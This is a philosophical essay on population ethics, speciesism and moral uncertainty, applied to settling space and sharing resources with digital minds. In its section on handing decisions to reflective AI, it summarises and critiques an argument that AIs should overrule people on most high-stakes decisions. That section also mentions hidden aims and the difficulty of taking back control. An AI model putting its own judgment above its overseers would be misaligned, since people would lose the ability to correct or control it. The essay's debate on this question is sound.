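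In the physicist Max Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017), 14,866 visitors to a website answered questions such as "Do you want life spreading into the cosmos?" They also chose among twelve futures from his book *Life 3.0*, including one in which AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit. The respondents volunteered, so they can't represent the public. Someone whose favourite was another future might still find replacement by AIs acceptable, or much better than an empty universe.

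A simple survey could directly test how much of the opposition to extinction comes from the loss of minds and how much from the loss of humans. Participants could compare three outcomes: humans continue; everyone becomes sterile and no other minds ever arise; everyone becomes sterile and a happy nonhuman civilisation arises later. Half could read that this civilisation descended from machines humans had built, and half that it had no connection with humans. All participants could then say separately how good each outcome would be and whether anyone should bring it about.

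### Explaining the preference for humans away

In studies of speciesism, most adults favour a human over a chimpanzee even after reading that the chimpanzee is just as clever and can suffer just as much. Some critics would give this preference no weight as evidence that humans matter more, because favouring one's own kind probably helped our ancestors to survive, and would have done so whether or not humans really mattered more. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Shiller gives a short version of it when he remarks that creatures attached to their own existence will resist his conclusion.

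Caviola, Everett and Faber found that people who score high on speciesism also tend to score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia. In his summary, Caviola stresses that the research is purely descriptive, but he suggests that the link might make us question speciesism too. The link gives critics of speciesism only a weak reason to question it. For example, suspicious people may be more likely both to lock their doors and to dislike foreigners, but locking the door would still be sensible. A correlation across a population is also weak evidence about any particular person who favours humans and has no racial prejudice.

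Wilks et al. suggest, based on their results with children, that people may learn to prioritize humans from the society around them. Learning a belief this way doesn't discredit it, since children also have to be taught that slavery was wrong.

The main reply to the debunking argument is that impartial intuitions have causes too. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own species may have strengthened kinship and cooperation, and that noticing intelligence in others may have helped early humans spot useful allies and dangerous liars. If the first origin discredits the view that species matters, the second seems to discredit the view that mental capacities matter, which many critics of speciesism hold instead. Even our horror of pain evolved because it kept our ancestors away from fires and predators. If we rejected every judgment with a history like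 this, we would also have to reject the judgment that the animals with the parasite are badly off.

A defender of impartiality could answer that evolution is unlikely to have produced equal concern for distant strangers, let alone for composers of another species, so that concern must have come from reasoning. This answer has some force, but reasoning needs premises. Sidgwick's argument starts from the judgment that a sensible person cares equally about all the parts of her life, and that judgment presumably has a causal history too.

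Thinking harder doesn't reliably make people more impartial between species. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, found that people prioritized humans over animals more when asked to deliberate than when asked to think emotionally. This is hard to explain if the preference for humans is just a gut feeling. Schubert and colleagues found that people who did better on puzzles with tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. They treat this as a hint that careful thought supports that view. It is only a hint, because people who are good at puzzles aren't necessarily good at ethical reasoning.

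Debunking a belief works best when both sides already agree that its cause has nothing to do with its truth. If a judge gives harsher sentences before lunch, the sentences are suspect because everyone accepts that hunger is irrelevant to guilt. *Humans first*, by Caviola and his colleagues, similarly says that the case for putting humans first may weaken if its causes turn out to be ones that philosophers regard as morally irrelevant. But Singer and Williams disagree about whether species is morally irrelevant. If an experiment shows that species drives people's judgments, Williams could reply that he already held this view.

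The argument is a much greater threat to the view that humans have more value in an absolute sense. People who hold this view claim to have noticed a fact about the universe that favors humans, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the species that noticed such a fact were also the one it favored. The human captain who gives her medicine to the human settlement doesn't need to claim this. She can accept that evolution made her loyal to humans and still have good reason to help them, just as a father can accept that evolution made him love his daughter and still have good reason to pick her up from school.

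## Choosing when the views disagree

Suppose Nadia sits on a committee that must decide whether humanity should pay to settle distant planets with happy composers. She is 99 per cent confident in a person-affecting view, on which creating the composers does no good, and 1 per cent confident in the total view, on which their happiness counts in full. Her colleagues are confident in different views.

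The simplest rule is for each of them to act on the view they find most likely. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, show why this is unreliable. Someone might have 90 per cent confidence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it, and 10 per cent in egoism, the view that people should do whatever is best for themselves. Each version of utilitarianism gets only 9 per cent, so by this rule she should act as an egoist, even when all ten versions condemn the act.

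### Weighting each view by confidence

Another method treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, such as tomorrow's weather. For each view, Nadia works out how much better or worse settling would be than not settling, then multiplies that figure by her confidence in the view. She adds the results and votes to settle if the sum is positive.

Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017), work through a case like hers. Humanity can settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. To start the process, people on Earth must give up 10 per cent of their quality of life for a century.

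If one unit is the welfare of everyone on Earth over a century, the loss is 0.1 units. Each planet provides 2,000 centuries × 1/10 × 1/2 = 100 units, so all the planets together provide 10 million.

| View | Nadia's confidence | Value of settling | Confidence × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 99% | −0.1 | −0.099 |
| Total | 1% | about 10 million | about 100,000 |

Under this method, Nadia should settle other planets, although she is almost certain that settling them would do no good. The same is true if her confidence in the total view is anything above about one in 100 million, because on that view the stakes grow with every planet, while on the person-affecting view they can't exceed what people now alive stand to lose. Greaves and Ord's settlers are human, but composers with the same welfare would count equally on the total view.

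One reply is that the two views may not share a scale. Suppose Nadia is equally confident in the average view and the total view, and compares 4 people who each have a welfare of 50 with 16 people who each have a welfare of 25. The larger group is worse by 25 on the average view and better by 200 on the total view, so it wins if she compares those numbers directly. The smaller group wins if she first multiplies the average view's figures by a million, and nothing in that view rules this out, because it doesn't fix the size of its units.

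In the settlement case, the value of helping a person who is already alive is a natural common unit, because it is the same on both views. Nadia could instead make the gap between the best and worst options equally large on every view. With only two options, she would then follow the view she finds more likely, which is not the total view.

Critics also compare the method to falling for a mugger who has no weapon. He claims to have secret powers and promises any amount of happiness you name in exchange for your wallet. However little you believe him, a large enough promise makes handing it over the better bet. Greaves and Ord accept that something has gone wrong in this case. But they think an honest enquirer should give the total view or a critical-level view a probability of at least about 1 per cent, and people sensibly insure their homes when they think the chance of ever making a claim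 is well below that.

That is a good answer for Nadia, but it is much less helpful to someone whose confidence is one in a billion and who reads Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 future lives, because under the same method that person should pay too.

Enormous stakes don't always favour creating more minds, either. Suppose Nadia also gives 1 per cent to a view on which one life of torment outweighs a million happy lives, and she expects one settler in every thousand to be tormented. Every thousand settlers then add the value of roughly a thousand happy lives on the total view but subtract roughly a million on this one, so she should now stay at home.

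### A parliament of views

Bostrom (2009) suggested a method that limits the influence of high stakes, though he called it a metaphor and didn't think it was exactly correct. Nadia imagines a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide.

In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The other parties then have a reason to bargain with a party that holds 10 of 100 seats, because it has a one-in-ten chance of getting its way. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so Nadia never has to do something that almost no delegate wanted.

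Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her delegates care only about human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty count the pig's welfare but not the clams', and want the linguine. Ten count the clams as well and want the curry, and the remaining twenty represent a rule against eating pork. Sixty delegates object strongly to the pie and ten to the linguine, but none objects strongly to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to agree on the curry.

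The total view gets one of Nadia's hundred delegates, whether the committee is discussing ten planets or ten billion. That delegate probably can't persuade the others to accept a 10 per cent sacrifice, but might win support for a programme that requires a smaller one by giving way on other matters.

However, majority preferences can form a cycle. In the earlier comparison of populations, the species-weighted total ranked the futures Human, Other, Empty. A critical-level view ranked them Other, Empty, Human with a threshold of 55, and Empty, Human, Other with a threshold of 65. If each ranking has a third of the delegates, two thirds prefer Human to Other, two thirds prefer Other to Empty, and two thirds prefer Empty to Human. The result then depends on which pair they vote on. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect. The problem would disappear if the delegates settled every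 decision of Nadia's life at once, but nobody could work out what they would choose.

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes a version in which each view gets a share of a person's resources instead of a share of the votes. This suits decisions about space, because there is so much of it to divide.

### One galaxy in a hundred billion

*Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014) quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom imagines an AI that tries to produce the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might turn the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Everyone would probably die, because human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom would prefer to keep the Milky Way for humans, other animals and their descendants, and let the AI convert the other hundred billion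 galaxies.

On the total view, losing one galaxy in 10^11 leaves 99.999999999 per cent of what the universe could have provided. Someone with a human-centred view, who wants human families, languages and music to flourish for billions of years, could have nearly all of that within the Milky Way. Suppose it gives her 95 per cent of what she would get from owning everything, and that humans would leave the distant galaxies empty. If her view has 60 delegates and the total view has 40, they face these prospects:

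| Outcome | Human-centred view | Total view |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control everything | 100% | almost 0% |
| Hedonium everywhere | 0% | 100% |
| A 60–40 lottery between those two | 60% | 40% |
| Milky Way for humans, hedonium elsewhere | 95% | 99.999999999% |

Both sides do far better under the division than under the lottery, even if the total view has 99 delegates. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* proposes a similar division, with 0.01 per cent of resources going to humans and the rest to digital minds that can get much more welfare from the same resources. It suggests that humans might still have over 90 per cent of what they could want, because digital minds would make the economy much richer.

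Häggström objects that a tiny fraction can be an enormous amount. If the other galaxies will contain hedonium either way, whoever programs the AI is deciding only what happens in the Milky Way. That choice might be between 10^24 thriving beings and 10^45 even happier ones. He thinks defending the preserve by pointing to the other galaxies may be like excusing a murder because more than 7 billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve but doubts that someone who gives morality great weight could choose it.

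He is right about a person who fully accepts the total view and already controls everything, since she would gain nothing by sparing a galaxy. But a total utilitarian with only a 40 per cent chance of getting any galaxies would benefit greatly from giving up one to secure the rest. The two methods disagree in Nadia's case. Her imaginary delegates would probably accept the preserve, but weighting the views by confidence would lead her to reject it, because 1 per cent of 10^45 happy beings would outweigh everyone alive.

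### Handing decisions to reflective AI

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog includes a division of this kind in a much larger proposal. Humans would keep full control of the solar system and a large share of other resources. AI would decide what to do with everything else, and would eventually make most other high-stakes decisions too.

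The case for this is that AI could be more virtuous than people, because designers can try to make it virtuous, whereas people didn't evolve for virtue. It could also be cleverer, and fast enough to keep up with the technology it would have to manage. Advice from AI wouldn't be enough, because people often ignore moral advice they dislike. For example, Bentham's Bulldog expects that most people wouldn't much care if a superintelligent AI told them that wild animals' suffering was hugely important.

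The AIs would have to consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future shaped by a compromise between reasonable values would have less than a tenth of the value of one shaped by the right values, and that an unguided future would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If there are no moral truths to find, the AIs should act like a parliament. If careful reflection would lead half of humanity to the total view, 30 per cent to a person-affecting view and 20 per cent to a critical-level view, each view would get that share of the seats.

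Humans should hand over most decisions to AIs only when the AIs meet six conditions. There must be strong evidence that they have no hidden aims. They must be good at moral philosophy, remain willing to revise their values, and have preferences that don't change without good reason. They must also be far more intelligent than humans, and have made good decisions in less important work, such as running a company.

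The AIs' best future might seem alien to humans, but Bentham's Bulldog answers that humans would keep their own region. Making today's values permanent everywhere would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society. If you would refuse a drink once you learned it was poisoned, you have a reason to refuse it now. Likewise, you have a reason to pursue whatever you would care about if you were wiser.

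The drink is a poor comparison because learning about the poison helps you get something you already want, to stay alive, while moral reflection might replace what you want. Williams could agree that you shouldn't drink the poison and still deny that you have any reason to help create a future you could never come to care about. A stronger reply is that most people who believe in moral truths want to follow them, and that if there are no moral truths, the AIs would be working from human values.

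Intelligence wouldn't guarantee that AIs followed moral truths. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that an AI would also need to be able to discover these truths and be moved to act by discovering them. Bentham's Bulldog wants designers to build in that motivation and test for it, and defends letting AI overrule people by arguing that giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves wouldn't improve them. But everyone can see who won a chess game, whereas if an AI announced that the total view was correct, even professional philosophers would disagree about whether it had made a mistake.

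### Who would keep the bargain?

Handing over most decisions would leave humans governing very little outside their own region. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already let elected representatives decide for them and don't let children vote. Digital minds might also vastly outnumber humans, so excluding them from power could disenfranchise many more beings. But voters can remove their representatives, and children can vote once they grow up. Bentham's Bulldog does suggest a legal way for humans to take back control if the handover happens early, though they might struggle to use it against much cleverer minds.

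The argument from numbers also applies only once the digital minds exist. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* asks what would happen if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably limit how many each person could make. If people could copy themselves, they might have to share their votes with the copies. Similar limits on digital minds needn't be unfair.

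According to the same paper, it is easier to describe a future in which both groups do well than to stop one from mistreating the other later. Humans could create a large majority of happy digital minds that wanted to keep the agreement. Designing someone to consent is troubling, but the paper argues that programmers have to give a digital mind preferences of some kind.

*A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) describes a physical obstacle. Because space is expanding, a ship or signal leaving today can only reach galaxies now within about 16.6 billion light years. Journeys and messages use up that distance. Suppose colonists travel at almost the speed of light to a galaxy 6 billion light years away and start to torture other minds. Their voyage uses 6 billion of the 16.6 billion light years, and news of the torture uses another 6 billion coming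 back. That leaves 4.6 billion, which is too little for an order to stop to reach them. About 96 per cent of the reachable volume is too far away for such an order to arrive.

Distance would protect humans too, since colonists more than 8.3 billion light years away could never return to attack them. But humans who wanted to prevent torture in those galaxies would have to put reliable safeguards in place before the ships left. As with seeding, a larger future would multiply both the harm from a mistake and the good from success.

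A mistake about sentience could be especially serious. An AI trying to get as much happiness as possible from each galaxy would look for the system that could be happy using the fewest resources. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that many theories of consciousness precise enough to apply to computers seem to imply that extremely simple systems are conscious. An AI that relied on such a theory might fill the universe with the systems whose consciousness people have most reason to doubt.

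Suppose it is 60 per cent confident that design A can feel and 40 per cent confident that only design B can. Using A everywhere has the higher expected value, but leaves a 40 per cent chance that a hundred billion galaxies contain no experience. Using both equally guarantees half of the possible value. A strict total utilitarian would choose A everywhere, but many people would prefer the guaranteed half.

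### What a bargain can settle

Dividing space can settle the dispute between someone who is loyal to humanity and a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, because one galaxy may be enough for the loyal person. But someone who wanted as many happy humans as possible and gave composers no weight would want all hundred billion galaxies, and so would the total utilitarian. Splitting the galaxies equally would give each side half of what it wanted, which is no better on average than tossing a coin for all of them.

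Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that people with rival views can gain from a deal if the same beings can satisfy both. People who value only bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create minds that are blissful and wise. But two people who want the whole universe to worship different gods have little to gain from a deal.

A region of space also can't satisfy someone who objects to suffering wherever it occurs. If you think nobody should torture a child, you won't be satisfied by a promise to do it only in other galaxies. A bargain could include a ban on creating minds in agony, and people with most views would lose very little by accepting one. The ban still wouldn't satisfy a negative utilitarian who prefers Empty, because even a happy human galaxy would contain toothache and grief. It might also contain billions of starving frogs, and Bentham's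 Bulldog admits that sparing the nearby region could leave serious moral errors there.

Bargaining can give people a new reason to cause suffering. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives up some of his resources. On views that give suffering extra weight, the suffering could outweigh most of the good elsewhere if people used even a small share of the universe's resources to carry out threats like this.

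A view's influence in Nadia's imaginary parliament depends on how likely she thinks it is to be true, but in a real negotiation it depends largely on power. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* warns that dividing things by bargaining strength comes close to "might makes right". Forethought is more hopeful that a minority who cared about digital minds could pay others to treat them well, since this might cost very little. But the minority would need something the others wanted, and a pig or a newly made digital mind would get nothing if no such minority cared about it.

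Some decisions also can't be settled by dividing things up. Nadia and her colleagues can share out the galaxies without agreeing on whether a composer's happiness matters as much as a human's. But if they have to decide whether to switch off a single machine that may be conscious, they can't give each side most of what it wants, so they will have to decide how much the machine's life might matter.
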